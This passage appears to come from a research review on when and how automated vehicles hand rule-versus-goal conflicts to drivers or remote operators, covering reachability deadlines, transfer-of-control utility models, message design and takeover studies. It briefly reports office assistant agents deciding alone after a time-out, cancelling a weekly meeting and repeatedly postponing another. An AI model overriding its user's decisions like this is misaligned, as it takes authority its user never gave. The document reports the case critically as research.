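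Planners handle this kind of uncertainty with reachable sets. A reachable set contains every state (position and velocity) a vehicle could be in at a given time. The software predicts everywhere other road users might be, then calculates which states the car could reach without entering those places. If the car's set is empty at the end of the period considered, the car has no way to avoid a collision.

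In *Worst-case Analysis of the Time-To-React Using Reachable Sets*, Söntges, Koschi and Althoff use reachable sets to find how long a car can follow its current path before it must take evasive action. Their algorithm picks a moment on the path and calculates the reachable set from there. If the set becomes empty, the car has no escape from that moment, and the algorithm tries an earlier one. Otherwise it tries a later one. Each test halves the interval left to search, because a car that has no escape at one moment cannot gain one by continuing on the same path.

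To calculate quickly, the method represents the car as a point with limited speed and acceleration. This point can do everything a real car can and somewhat more, so if it has no escape, neither does a real car. On a rural road with a stationary obstacle ahead and a speed of 20 metres per second, the method showed that no escape existed after 0.8 seconds. A separate search found an escape path that started at 0.7 seconds. In a scene with three other vehicles at a T-junction, no escape existed after 0.5 seconds, and the search found a path that started at 0.3 seconds. Each reachable set took less than 100 milliseconds to calculate, plus about 30 milliseconds to predict the movements of each road user.

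This result is an upper bound, a time after which escape is certainly impossible. That suits a system that should leave the driver in control until a crash is unavoidable. A car that waits for an answer needs a lower bound, a time until which escape is certainly possible. If it waited 0.8 seconds at the rural obstacle, its last chance to escape might have passed at 0.75 seconds.

Pek and Althoff, in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, give a lower bound on how long the car can wait. They define a state as safe if the car can move from it, without a collision, to another safe state. Because this definition is circular, it needs a starting point, and they use a car standing still in an allowed area behind a stopped vehicle. They then work backwards to find the states from which the car can still reach that position. Their time-to-react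 is the longest time the car can continue on its path and stay within these states. To keep the computation fast, they calculate only part of the safe set, using formulas for the distance a car needs to stop or change lane. The car may therefore stop waiting earlier than necessary, but not too late.

For this guarantee, Pek and Althoff assume that other vehicles' maximum acceleration is known, that they do not reverse, that they keep safe distances, and that they change lanes only into lanes with the same direction of travel. They also assume correct software and redundant hardware. If the car crosses the solid line to pass, it makes a lane change that Pek and Althoff assume other vehicles never make, so an oncoming automated vehicle that uses the same assumptions would not plan for it.

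*Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) criticises reachability analysis as too conservative for complex traffic. The set of places another vehicle might occupy grows with time until it blocks the road. Designers can limit this growth by shortening the prediction period, but the planner's behaviour then depends on the length they choose. In a value conflict, excessive caution removes options before the recipient has considered them, usually leaving only the option to stop.

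### A verified stop at every moment

A car does not have to calculate its deadline in advance if it repeatedly checks that the deadline has not arrived. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff's vehicle carries out its intended movement only after verifying that the movement is safe. It also has a fail-safe trajectory, an emergency path it follows if the intended movement leads to a critical situation.

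The argument is inductive. The car starts with a verified way to stop, and before each step it checks that it will still have one afterward. If so, it proceeds. Otherwise, it carries out the stop it verified earlier. With steps of a tenth of a second, the car approaching the van could continue until 6.7 seconds, when it would brake because another step would take it past the 6.75-second limit.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies this principle to roads where parked vehicles or buildings hide other traffic. The car follows an optimistic plan only if it will still have a safe fallback at the next step, whatever other road users do. This guarantee holds only if the car starts in a safe state and the calculated reachable sets include every possible movement. *SanDRA* (2025) applies similar checks to driving decisions proposed by a language model. The checks do not depend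 on who proposes the action, so a car could also use them on a remote operator's instruction before obeying it.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the resulting guarantee "legal safety". The vehicle never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules, but it may still be in one that somebody else causes by breaking them. The vehicle itself must also comply with traffic regulations at all times, according to *Looking into the Future*, an article in the Technical University of Munich's research magazine, *Faszination Forschung*. Such a system can calculate how late the vehicle can begin the stop. To calculate how late it can begin the pass, the system would need a version of the rules in which the recipient can lift the ban on crossing the line while every other rule stays in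 force.

The same article reports that the software looks three to six seconds ahead. That is long enough to verify each step, but not to verify a 12.5-second wait when it begins. If the car gives the operator a remaining time, that time is a forecast and may shorten if a pedestrian steps out.

A forecast is still useful to someone who has to decide how carefully to study the scene. *The Safety Shell* (2023) offers a formula for one, the "last safe intervention time". The software calculates the risk of switching from the planned path to an escape path after one step, two steps and so on, using several independent models of the surroundings. The last safe intervention time is the latest switch that keeps the risk below a threshold in every model. This is probably the closest existing formula to a last feasible handover point, although it covers only the fallback. It also gives a weaker guarantee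 than a verified trajectory, because it permits a small risk and somebody has to choose the threshold.

All these methods calculate when a collision becomes unavoidable, but in a value conflict the last chance to obey a rule can matter as much. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, translate traffic rules into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold and when. The time-to-violation is when a planned path first breaks a rule. The time-to-comply is the last moment before then when the car can still switch to a path that obeys the rule. If no such path exists, the time-to-comply is minus infinity.

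For a car that has provisionally planned to pass the van, the time-to-violation is the moment its wheels would touch the solid line. The time-to-comply is the last moment at which it can abandon the plan and stop in its lane. Lin and colleagues change the plan as late as possible, which preserves most of the original path. They tested the method in simulators and in a real car, which it brought to a halt at a stop line, for example. Their system repairs every violation it can, regardless of whether the violation might be justified, but a recipient could see from its calculation how long the lawful option remains open. One could define similar times for other values, such as the last moment at which the passenger can still make the appointment.

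### When an answer is no longer worth waiting for

A car that has stopped behind the van has no physical deadline. It could wait for an hour, but at some point waiting would become absurd. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) offers a way to calculate when that point comes. The method grew out of the Electric Elves, software assistants that arranged meetings and meals for a research group at the University of Southern California.

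An early version of the assistant learned from examples when to leave a decision to its user, and then waited indefinitely for a reply while the other people sat in the meeting room. The developers added a five-minute time limit, after which the assistant decided by itself. One assistant then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not answered in time. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

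The fixed limit failed because the situations differed too much. Users took about five minutes to reply at a workstation, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when the question was whether to give a talk. Acting alone after five minutes worked well if the assistant's decision was nearly as good as the user's, but badly if the user's was ten times better. These findings come from office software, where a mistake can mean a missed meeting. A fixed time-out has the same problem in a car that calls a driver on one trip and a remote operator on the next.

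Scerri and colleagues replace the single handover with a "transfer-of-control strategy", a planned sequence of handovers and measures to gain time. The simplest useful one is to ask a person, wait until time T, and then decide alone. Let Qh be the expected quality of the human's decision and Qa that of the agent's. W(t) is the cost of having waited until t, P(t) is the probability density of a reply at t, and S(T) is the probability that no reply has come by T. (Scerri and colleagues write EQ for the qualities and P⊤ for the density.) If the qualities stay constant, the expected utility is

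EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Qh − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Qa − W(T)]

The integral covers the cases in which the human replies in time, and the last term covers those in which the agent has to act. Scerri and colleagues note that one can find the best T by differentiating. The terms P(T)W(T) cancel, which leaves

EU′(T) = P(T) (Qh − Qa) − S(T) W′(T)

Dividing by S(T) gives a rule that they do not write out in this form. The hazard h(t) = P(t)/S(t) is the rate at which replies arrive, given that none has come so far. The agent should keep waiting while

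h(t) (Qh − Qa) > W′(t)

The left side is the expected gain from waiting another second, and the right side is the loss from waiting. If the agent's own decision improves with time, for instance because the van's driver may return, the left side should also include the rate of that improvement.

Suppose the car has stopped behind the van, next to a side road that offers a lawful detour. The car may take the detour without permission, but the expected outcome is worse than that of the operator's decision by the equivalent of 120 seconds of delay to one vehicle. The operator takes 20 seconds on average to reply, at a constant hazard of 0.05 per second. Each second of waiting delays the car and every vehicle queued behind it by one second. Another vehicle joins the queue every ten seconds, so the total delay grows at a rate of W′(t) = 1 + t/10. The expected gain from waiting for the operator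 is 0.05 × 120 = 6 seconds of delay avoided per second. W′(t) reaches 6 after 50 seconds, and the car should then take the detour if the operator hasn't replied. The probability of no reply by then is about 8%.

On average, this policy saves 63 vehicle-seconds compared with taking the detour at once. Giving up after 10 seconds saves only 36, while waiting until an answer arrives saves 60. With these figures, giving up too early loses much more time than waiting too long.

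The car should wait less time for a slower operator. If the average reply takes 60 seconds, the limit falls from 50 seconds to 10. If it takes 100 seconds, the limit falls to 2, so there is little point in asking. The car should also give up sooner if its question may never have reached the operator. The longer the silence lasts, the more likely it is that the message was lost, and the less likely a reply is to arrive in the next second. With a 10% chance of a lost message and the original average reply time of 20 seconds, the limit falls from 50 seconds to 30.

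The rule can mislead because it compares only the gain and loss from waiting at the present moment. Nobody can reply in the first second or two, while they are still reading the question. The chance of an immediate reply (the hazard) is then close to zero, so a car that applied the rule literally would stop waiting at once. The car has to compare the expected utility of whole waiting periods instead. On the approach to the van, the physical limit also applies. The car loses almost nothing by waiting while it is still travelling at full speed, so it should usually wait until the last feasible handover point or until it begins to slow down.

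Scerri and colleagues also show that the agent should never take the decision back if the hazard is constant and the penalty for waiting grows at a steady rate. The comparison is then the same at every moment, so if waiting was worthwhile at the start, it remains worthwhile indefinitely. In the van example, the car stops waiting because the queue grows.

Slowing down on the approach corresponds to a 𝒟 action in the model, which changes the timetable to allow more time for a decision but has a drawback of its own. Such an action is most valuable when the chance of a reply is neither very high nor very low. The van example shows the same pattern, assuming a constant hazard for replies. If the average reply takes 5 seconds, slowing down raises the chance of an answer in time from 65% to 92%. If replies take 1 second on average, the chance is above 99% without slowing. If they take a minute,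 slowing down raises it only from 8% to 19%. The meeting that an assistant postponed almost 50 times suggests that one clear reduction in speed may be better than repeated small ones that confuse the driver behind.

The term Qh − Qa is the weak point when the model is applied to value conflicts. Like learning to defer, it presupposes an agreed ranking of values, which here must also be expressed in the same unit as the cost of waiting. The 120 seconds in the example depend on such a ranking, though the example doesn't state it. Qh − Qa may also have little to do with the quality of the decision. If a designer wants a person to decide because the manufacturer lacks the authority, the designer would have to give the human's decision a bonus for legitimacy, and there is no agreed figure for that.

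Hard constraints avoid part of this difficulty. Users of the Electric Elves could forbid their assistants to take certain actions, and where possible the software compared expected utility only among strategies that obeyed those prohibitions. A car could treat the limits of its value-aligned operational design domain the same way, choosing only among permitted actions such as detours and further waiting, however harmful the wait becomes.

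### Planning for a transfer that may fail

Scerri and colleagues turned their strategies into a Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing a sequence of actions whose results are uncertain. *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) applied a related model to cars that can drive themselves only on some roads. A person has to take over before the car reaches a road it cannot handle.

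The model works at two levels. The lower level manages a single transfer of control to the driver. It tracks the time remaining, the last message sent and the driver's state, which the car can only infer from imperfect sensors. At each moment, it decides whether to send another message, and what kind, or to abort the transfer and have the car pull over. Its messages can become more insistent as time runs out, but it also accounts for the annoyance that too many messages cause. The upper level plans the route using the lower level's estimates of how likely a transfer is to succeed, so it can avoid a road where the driver would have to take over at short notice.

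Wray and colleagues call a system strong if its best plan guarantees that whoever is in control can always handle the situation, and weak otherwise. In a longer paper of the same title, Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein show that their model provides the guarantees they require, and test it on road data from ten cities. One could adapt the model to value conflicts by replacing the ability to drive on a road with the authority to make a decision. If no operator is likely to be available, a route planner might then avoid a street where delivery vans often block the lane, so that the conflict never arises.

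The lower level assumes that the car can always abort a transfer safely. On the two-lane road, a car that keeps its speed can do this only until 6.75 seconds. After that, it cannot stop behind the van at the planned braking rate. The model also assumes that the human can drive everywhere, but a passenger asleep in a robotaxi cannot drive.

Both models need estimates of how people respond, and later work has explored learning such estimates from experience. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) describe a "competence-aware system" that starts with an estimate of its own ability at different levels of autonomy and updates it from human feedback. The system adjusts how much it does alone, taking into account the burden of human help. They report benefits in experiments on robot delivery and automated driving.

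This is sensible for a technical skill, such as recognising an empty bag after operators have confirmed a hundred times that the object ahead is one. But if operators permit the car to cross a solid line a hundred times, it learns to predict their answer without gaining the right to give that answer itself. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), a survey from November, cautions that greater autonomy should not replace respect for the limits a user has chosen. It also lists what transfer models for current software agents still have to account for, including permissions, whether an action is reversible and whether a human is available. The same factors matter at the van. If the car waits another ten seconds, it can usually still pass later, but once it has pulled out in front of an oncoming car, it may be unable to go back.

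## What must the vehicle tell the recipient?

A takeover request for a failed radar can be a plain alarm, because the driver obviously has to take over the driving. An alarm for the blocked lane is harder to interpret. The driver sees a working car slowing down behind a van and may conclude that the car has failed to detect the free lane on the left. *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in technical handovers. A car approaches a sharp curve in thin fog and issues a takeover request because of the curve. The driver may think the fog caused the request and hesitate over whether to steer or brake first.

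To settle a value conflict, the recipient needs to know which goals clash, how the vehicle interprets the scene and which options remain. They also need to know how long they have to answer and what the vehicle will do if they don't. Rakow and colleagues want the vehicle to generate an explanation from its conflict model and tailor it to what the recipient already knows.

### Explanations built from goals, beliefs and behaviour

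If a conflict has already occurred, the vehicle reports the manoeuvre it attempted, the goal, the situation, and how another road user prevented the manoeuvre. It might report, "While the oncoming lane was clear, the car tried to pass the van to arrive on time, but another car pulled out of a side road and forced it back."

If the vehicle only predicts a conflict, it reports its own plan, goal and view of the situation, followed by its assumptions about the other party's view, goal and next move. For example, it might report, "The car plans to pull out to pass the van. Its assumptions are that the driver behind has not seen the van, wants to overtake and is about to do so." This shows the recipient which parts are guesses, so a remote operator who can see the driver behind braking can correct the assumption that the driver is about to overtake.

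Both forms assume that another road user does something. In a value conflict, the other party is E, the imagined agent that stands for the car's obligations and takes no action. The closest equivalent would be "The car could pass the van and arrive on time, but it would have to cross a solid line." This explains the clash of goals, but designers still have to add the options, the deadline and the fallback, which neither form includes.

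Work on communication between machines offers a way to add the options. Reinecke and Schupp (2026), in *Let's Talk This Out*, argue that a component that cannot reach its goal should report which assumption failed and what range of values would have worked. In their example, a wind turbine must produce between 6 and 7 units of energy but produces only 4.76, because a turbine upwind takes 30% of its wind. It calculates that it could meet its target if it lost at most 2/17 of its wind, or about 12%, and sends that range to the other turbine, which replies with a new value or a refusal.

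In the van example, such a message would list the smallest changes that would resolve the conflict, such as permission to cross the line once or the passenger's agreement to a few minutes' delay. An ethical module could process this directly. However, the method requires each component to model exactly how the shared quantities affect its target. This is realistic for wind but much less so for courtesy.

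Generating explanations also takes time. *Explain It for Safety* (Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues, 2026) proposes preparing them during design as a tree of logical reasons. In one example, a car swerves into the oncoming lane because that lane is relatively free, the obstacle is too close for braking and the roadside is blocked. On the road, the car only has to find the branch that applies and translate it for the recipient. The paper also distinguishes operational explanations, which tell the recipient what to do, from factual ones, which describe the problem. A recipient who has to settle a value conflict mainly needs factual explanations, because an instruction would already contain the decision.

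### Which facts are relevant?

Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, asks what a vehicle must know and perceive to act as well as it could with complete information. A car approaching a pedestrian crossing must slow down for people who want to cross, regardless of their number or the colour of their shirts. Their number becomes relevant if the car is also meant to save time, because a large group takes longer to cross and a detour may be quicker.

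In the formal definition, a combination of knowledge, observations and possible beliefs is "weakly relevant" if it lets the vehicle perform that well and no smaller combination does. Several combinations may qualify. Suppose a car must calculate its average acceleration, and rain distorts its position readings but not its speed readings. The car needs speed and time, but if it knows that it will not rain, position and time work just as well.

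Rakow's definition concerns the vehicle's own decisions, but it suggests a test for messages too. The vehicle can omit a fact if the recipient would give the same answer without it. It need not mention the appointment to the person in the driver's seat, who already knows about it, but it has to tell a remote operator.

The test is harder to apply to a value conflict because which facts matter depends on how the recipient ranks the goals. The queue behind the van may be decisive for an operator who would permit crossing a solid line to clear a jam, but it is irrelevant to one who would never permit crossing. Since the car has no information about which kind of operator will answer, its message has to include every fact that could matter under a reasonable ranking. This will probably make it longer than a message about a purely technical problem.

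Another of Rakow's examples shows why a car should not simply copy its beliefs into a message. A car has to decide whether to turn before another car passes. Its sensor always swaps red and blue, and its beliefs about how red and blue cars behave are swapped too. The errors cancel out, so the car acts correctly. But a remote operator who received a warning about a red car would look for the wrong vehicle.

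### Two messages for the blocked lane

Suppose the car slows down gently as soon as it detects the van, so an answer is due after 12.5 seconds. After three seconds it is confident that the van will stay, which leaves 9.5 seconds. It could then give the driver this spoken message:

> Van blocking lane. Solid line. Car is stopping. Take over to pass.

At 150 words a minute, the message takes about five seconds to speak. The driver does not have to decide in the remaining four and a half seconds, because if they do nothing, the car stops with enough room to pull out later, and they can take over then. The message therefore contains no deadline. It also leaves out whether the oncoming lane is clear, because the car's sensors reach only 250 metres ahead and a driver who heard "lane clear" might pull out without looking.

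Now suppose that nobody on board can drive. The car has stopped behind the van, next to the side road that offers a detour, and gives a remote operator a minute to answer:

> The car has stopped behind a parked van with its hazard lights on and rear door open. The van is 85% likely to stay for more than five minutes. Four vehicles are waiting behind the car. Passing the van means crossing a solid centre line for about 30 metres, which takes 5.5 seconds. The oncoming lane is empty for 250 metres, the limit of the sensors. The car can wait, which is lawful but makes the passenger more than 3 minutes late; take the side road, which is lawful but makes the passenger 2 minutes late; or cross the line once, when the lane is clear, which breaks a traffic rule but keeps the passenger on time. If you don't answer within 60 seconds, the car will take the side road.

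An operator who reads 240 words a minute needs about 22 seconds to read this message, which leaves 38 seconds to study the camera images and decide. According to Schwammberger and colleagues, people can hold about seven items in working memory under normal conditions. The message contains more than that, so it should stay on the screen beside the images.

### What a yes-or-no question leaves out

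The car could instead send the question "May the car cross the solid line?" An operator could answer this faster, but would not learn that a lawful detour exists, how late the passenger would be or how far the car can see. The answer would also be ambiguous, because "no" could mean either wait or take the side road, and "yes" might not still apply thirty seconds later, with a lorry approaching.

*When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that remote guidance must take a form that the vehicle can interpret safely and unambiguously. At the van, a suitable answer would be permission to cross once, within the next thirty seconds, if the oncoming lane is empty as far as the sensors reach.

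A narrow factual question can conceal the value conflict. If the car sends the operator the question "Is the lane blocked?" and the software treats a truthful "yes" as permission to go round, the operator has unknowingly authorised a breach of the traffic rules.

Some interfaces let people give the car more detailed answers, though mostly about where it should go. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 participants guided automated vehicles past roadworks by planning a path, guiding the trajectory or setting waypoints. Each participant tried all three methods, with up to four vehicles requesting help at once. In *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), 14 experienced remote operators tested a touch screen for sending high-level commands. If an operator draws a path across a solid line on such a screen, the software could highlight the crossing and ask for confirmation,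 so that the operator notices the traffic rule as well as the route.

An operator who switches between four vehicles also needs each message to make sense on its own. Experts consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described how the operator confirms a notification, connects to the vehicle, and then assesses the situation before acting. One of them stressed that, after remote driving, the vehicle must report when it can drive itself again.

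### Do explanations help during a takeover?

The experiments on takeover messages concern technical handovers, so they offer only indirect evidence about value conflicts. They suggest that briefly stating the cause helps, and that longer explanations should come when the recipient is less busy.

In *Effect of Transparency and Message Framing on Drivers' Subjective Perceptions and Behaviors* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), 31 drivers approached an accident in a simulator with seven seconds' notice. Each driver received a different message on each of four drives, and two of the messages mentioned the accident. Mentioning it shortened the takeover time by 0.88 seconds, from an average of about 2.5 seconds. The standard error was 0.38 seconds, so the true reduction could plausibly be anything from 0.1 to 1.6 seconds. The comparison was also flawed, because the experimenter pressed the brake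 to imitate an automatic safety system when the message did not mention the accident. Drivers who felt the car slowing had less reason to hurry, which may explain part of the difference.

Matsuo and colleagues divided 45 drivers aged 22 to 28 into three equal groups. A simulated level 3 car asked the drivers to take over ten seconds before it reached a sharp curve or thick fog. One group heard only "Take over!" The second group also heard the cause, as in "Thick fog, take over!" The third group heard the cause too, and after they switched the automation back on, they heard a ten-second explanation of why the car could not handle the curve or fog.

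| | Request only | With cause | With cause and later explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score on the car's limits, out of 13 | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Improvement over request only (Hedges' g) | – | 1.06 | 1.53 |

Hedges' g measures the difference between groups in standard deviations, so both improvements are large. In a final test, the car approached a sharp curve without issuing a takeover request. Of the 15 drivers who had heard the explanations, 12 took over before the automation switched off, compared with 4 and 5 in the other groups.

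Workload did not differ significantly between the groups. But the explanation came after the takeover, when the drivers had little else to do, so this result does not show that an explanation during a takeover would be harmless. A ten-second explanation would have used up the entire notice period, while the car approached the van at full speed.

Longer messages can also be less effective. Matsuo and colleagues cite an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which "crosswalk ahead" helped drivers avoid crashes more than "crosswalk ahead, scan for pedestrians" did. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that messages with road death statistics can distract drivers and increase the risk of accidents. Giving reasons also makes messages longer. *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving on Driving Performance, Cognitive Load* (2024) examined coaching on a racetrack, where a typical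 instruction was "to the left edge of the track". Adding the reason, "to decrease the traction needed to get around the curve", nearly tripled its length. Such reasons were meant to teach general principles, which are of little use to a driver who has seconds to act.

If the car predicts early that it will need the driver, it can spread what it tells the driver over several messages. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested this with 32 drivers in a simulator, at planned motorway exits. Compared with a single request, a sequence of information, warning and command made drivers look at the road and take over sooner, and reduced their mental workload. The benefit was greatest for women and for drivers who waited for the command before responding.

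A vehicle can give early notice of a planned exit more easily than of a van. At 200 metres, the car in the earlier example estimated only a 60% chance of a long wait. If it notified the driver at that point, about four in ten notices would be needless, and drivers might learn to ignore them.

### How wording and order can steer the answer

A manufacturer that hands over a conflict because it lacks the authority to settle it should not word the message in a way that influences the answer. Zhang and colleagues compared messages such as "Slowing down = fewer collisions" with negative versions such as "Not slowing down = more collisions". The negative wording increased irritation and annoyance by 0.52 points on a five-point scale and lowered drivers' opinion of the message by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, but had no significant effect on takeover time. Because both versions recommended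 slowing down, the experiment could not show whether wording changes which option people choose.

In other settings, the wording of a choice has affected what people choose. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it.

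"Cross the line and get the passenger there on time" and "Break a traffic rule to avoid a short delay" both describe passing the van. The driver's message above also favours passing, because it gives passing as the reason to take over. "Take over to decide" would be more neutral but less clear. The operator's message is less slanted because it gives the legal status and the delay for every option, though it still puts the legal status first.

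The order of the options may matter too. A hurried operator might choose the first acceptable option, while a driver listening to a list might remember the last one best. A company could measure this by reversing the order in half of its requests. With 400 requests in each order, a rise in approvals from 50% to 60% would be nearly three standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

Rotating the order would even out such an effect across many requests, but it would not remove the influence of the fallback. If an operator cannot decide within a minute, the vehicle takes the side road because the designers chose that as the fallback. If the fallback were to wait behind the van, four other vehicles would also have to wait when the operator could not decide.

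## Can a driver settle the conflict in time?

A driver who hears "Van blocking lane" must notice the request, put down the phone, look up and work out what the traffic is doing, choose between waiting and passing, and carry out the choice. These stages can overlap, since a driver may brake while still looking for the van. Takeover research covers the choice much less than the other stages. After a technical failure there is usually only one sensible response, so experimenters have little reason to measure how long drivers take to choose.

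### Touching the wheel and making a choice

An ISO standard defines takeover time as the interval from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review, notes that researchers interpret that start in two ways. Some measure to the moment the driver is physically ready, for instance with hands back on the wheel. Others measure to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel.

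Liang and colleagues use the second meaning. Earlier experiments had found that drivers become physically ready about equally fast in different situations, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is largely a reflex. Since this time hardly changes with the difficulty of the scene, it is a poor measure of how well the driver has understood the scene.

Even a conscious input does not show that the driver has settled the value conflict. A driver who brakes firmly on seeing the van has taken over by this measure, but may not yet have checked the oncoming lane or considered whether the appointment justifies crossing the line. Braking is a sensible first move because it keeps both options open, so software would be wrong to record it as a decision to wait.

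### How long takeovers take

The review, which first appeared as a preprint in 2025, covers 100 articles. Its main figures vary widely:

| Quantity | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean takeover time by manufacturer (1,143 takeovers, four manufacturers) | 0.83–3.10 s | 1.14 s |
| Mean takeover time by study (520 cases from the literature) | 0.69–19.79 s | 2.72 s |
| Time budget that experimenters recommend | 5–15 s | – |
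| Recommended budget minus takeover time | – | 6.00 s |

Liang and colleagues list 23 causes of variation in takeover time and sort them into the demands of the situation and the capability of the driver. Traffic is one of the clearer causes. In one experiment they cite, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Other activities, especially mentally demanding ones, tend to lengthen takeovers. The evidence on age is mixed. One study found that older drivers who had been reading needed 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61, while another found no significant difference.

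Drivers also take over faster when their time budget is shorter. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, they took 2.10 seconds on average with a five-second budget and 2.89 seconds with a seven-second budget. The review links tight budgets to overreactions and poorer driving, so a fast takeover may be a sign of haste.

The distribution of takeover times also has a long tail, so an average doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for such data, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a median of 2.4, one driver in twenty needs more than 5.5 seconds and about one in a hundred needs more than 7.7.

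Experimenters most often give drivers seven seconds to take over. Gold and colleagues found that this left drivers with low situation awareness, meaning they knew too little about what was around the car and what might happen next. If the request comes much earlier, drivers may treat it as a false alarm, and their attention may drift back to what they were doing. Liang and colleagues therefore hypothesize that outcomes improve as drivers get more time, peak and then slowly decline, but they have not fitted this curve to data. The peak probably differs between people, since one study found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

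### A time budget for each driver

In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), the same researchers tested how much time drivers want. Fifty-seven people aged 18 to 72 each completed nine takeovers in a driving simulator. The car travelled at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway and issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have reached a crash site. There were 0, 10 or 20 other vehicles per kilometre. Participants did a memory task at one of three levels of difficulty until the request came. After the request, they had to change lane, pass the crash site and return.

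Nobody crashed, but participants generally wanted more than seven seconds. After each takeover, they stated how much more or less time they would have liked. Subtracting the takeover time from the preferred total gives the preferred buffer, the time a driver wants between regaining control and reaching the obstacle. The median was 6.35 seconds after takeovers of up to about three seconds and 5.30 seconds after slower ones. This led to a simple formula:

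time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer added to the predicted takeover time is 6.35 seconds if that time is at most three seconds, and 5.30 seconds otherwise. A driver who needs two seconds therefore gets 8.35 seconds, and one who needs four gets 9.3. The formula has an odd drop just above three seconds, where a driver who needs 3 seconds gets 9.35 but one who needs 3.1 gets only 8.4. Liang and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the preferred budgets, 6.14 seconds plus 0.86 times the takeover time, which avoids the drop.

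The researchers limit the buffer because driving and comfort stopped improving once it reached five or six seconds. But every driver in the experiment had a budget of seven seconds, so a buffer of five or six seconds means that the driver took over within one or two. Those drivers may have done better because they were more alert or the road was emptier, and the spare time may have made little difference. The participants also never tried an adaptive budget. The formula's budgets were 13% closer than a fixed seven seconds to the budgets participants had asked for. That is a modest gain, especially since the buffers came from those same requests.

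Drivers doing the memory task changed lane with less time left before a collision, yet the time they thought they needed did not change significantly. This effect is more worrying because distracted drivers may not notice that they need longer.

Suppose the car approaching the van predicts a takeover time of 2.7 seconds, for which the formula gives a time budget of about nine seconds. At a steady 20 metres per second, the car is ten seconds from the van when it detects it, and only seven seconds away once it can predict with confidence that the van will stay. If the car starts slowing to 10 metres per second as soon as it detects the van, 14.5 seconds remain when it can make that prediction. The driver then has about five seconds beyond the budget to weigh the solid line against the appointment. The formula doesn't allow time for this decision because the participants at the crash site had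 no such choice to make.

### Moral choices under time pressure

Experiments on moral choice at the wheel mostly use life-and-death dilemmas, which are very different from deciding whether to cross a solid line because a passenger is late. They can still help show whether people choose or merely react when they have only seconds.

People choose consistently when they have four seconds and very simple controls. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) analysed the decisions of 189 people who drove a car in virtual reality at 36 km/h. Figures stood in both lanes, and participants could choose a lane with the arrow keys but could not brake. When one lane held a single adult and the other held two, four or six, between 94% and 96% of participants spared the larger group. Participants had practised changing lanes and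 had seen the types of figures beforehand.

Giving drivers two seconds in a more realistic simulator produced very different results. Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making Behind the Wheel*, had 32 people drive by hand at 45 miles per hour through fog. The screen went black five times, for two seconds each, to imitate glances at something inside the car. Five pedestrians then appeared on a crossing directly ahead. For half of the drivers, a single pedestrian was approaching from the left, and only 43% of them swerved to spare the five. For the other half, the lane to the left was empty, so there was no dilemma, but six of the sixteen drivers still failed to avoid the group. The difference between the two halves could be due to chance. Most of the failures therefore probably had little to do with moral views and happened because drivers could not steer around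 the group in two seconds.

A longer view of the road may not be enough either. Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, tested 31 students in a simulator in which a bus and a truck approached in the opposite lane. Two seconds before the pair met the student's car, the rear vehicle pulled out into the car's path. When students first saw the pair 4, 5 or 7 seconds ahead, they spared the bus in 44%, 74% and 61% of cases, respectively. Direction mattered more than time, as students spared the bus in 80% of cases when they could do so by swerving right or going straight, but in only 40% when they had to swerve left. Overall, they swerved right about twice as often as left. The extra seconds gave them more time to look at the two vehicles but no more time to decide, because the danger always appeared two seconds ahead.

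In Kaul and Yamani's online study, *Ethics or Self-Preservation?*, participants monitoring a simulated automated car also responded much the same way regardless of the alternative. With five bollards ahead, about 96% intervened, whether the other lane was empty or held one bollard. They may have compared the number of bollards in each lane, or simply avoided whatever was in front.

### Taking over in the middle of a dilemma

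Experiments in which a driver takes over from an automated car during a dilemma seem to be rare, and Samuel and colleagues named such a test as future work. *Dynamic Modeling of the Human-Autonomy Collaboration in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems (ADAS)*, a master's thesis by Moran (2024), reports a similar experiment. A simulated car drove itself at 15 metres per second towards two pedestrians. When it was 35 metres away, they stepped into the road and labels such as "judge" or "terrorist" appeared above their heads. The 36 drivers had about 2.3 seconds to take over by braking or steering, and Moran had halved the braking strength to make stopping difficult.

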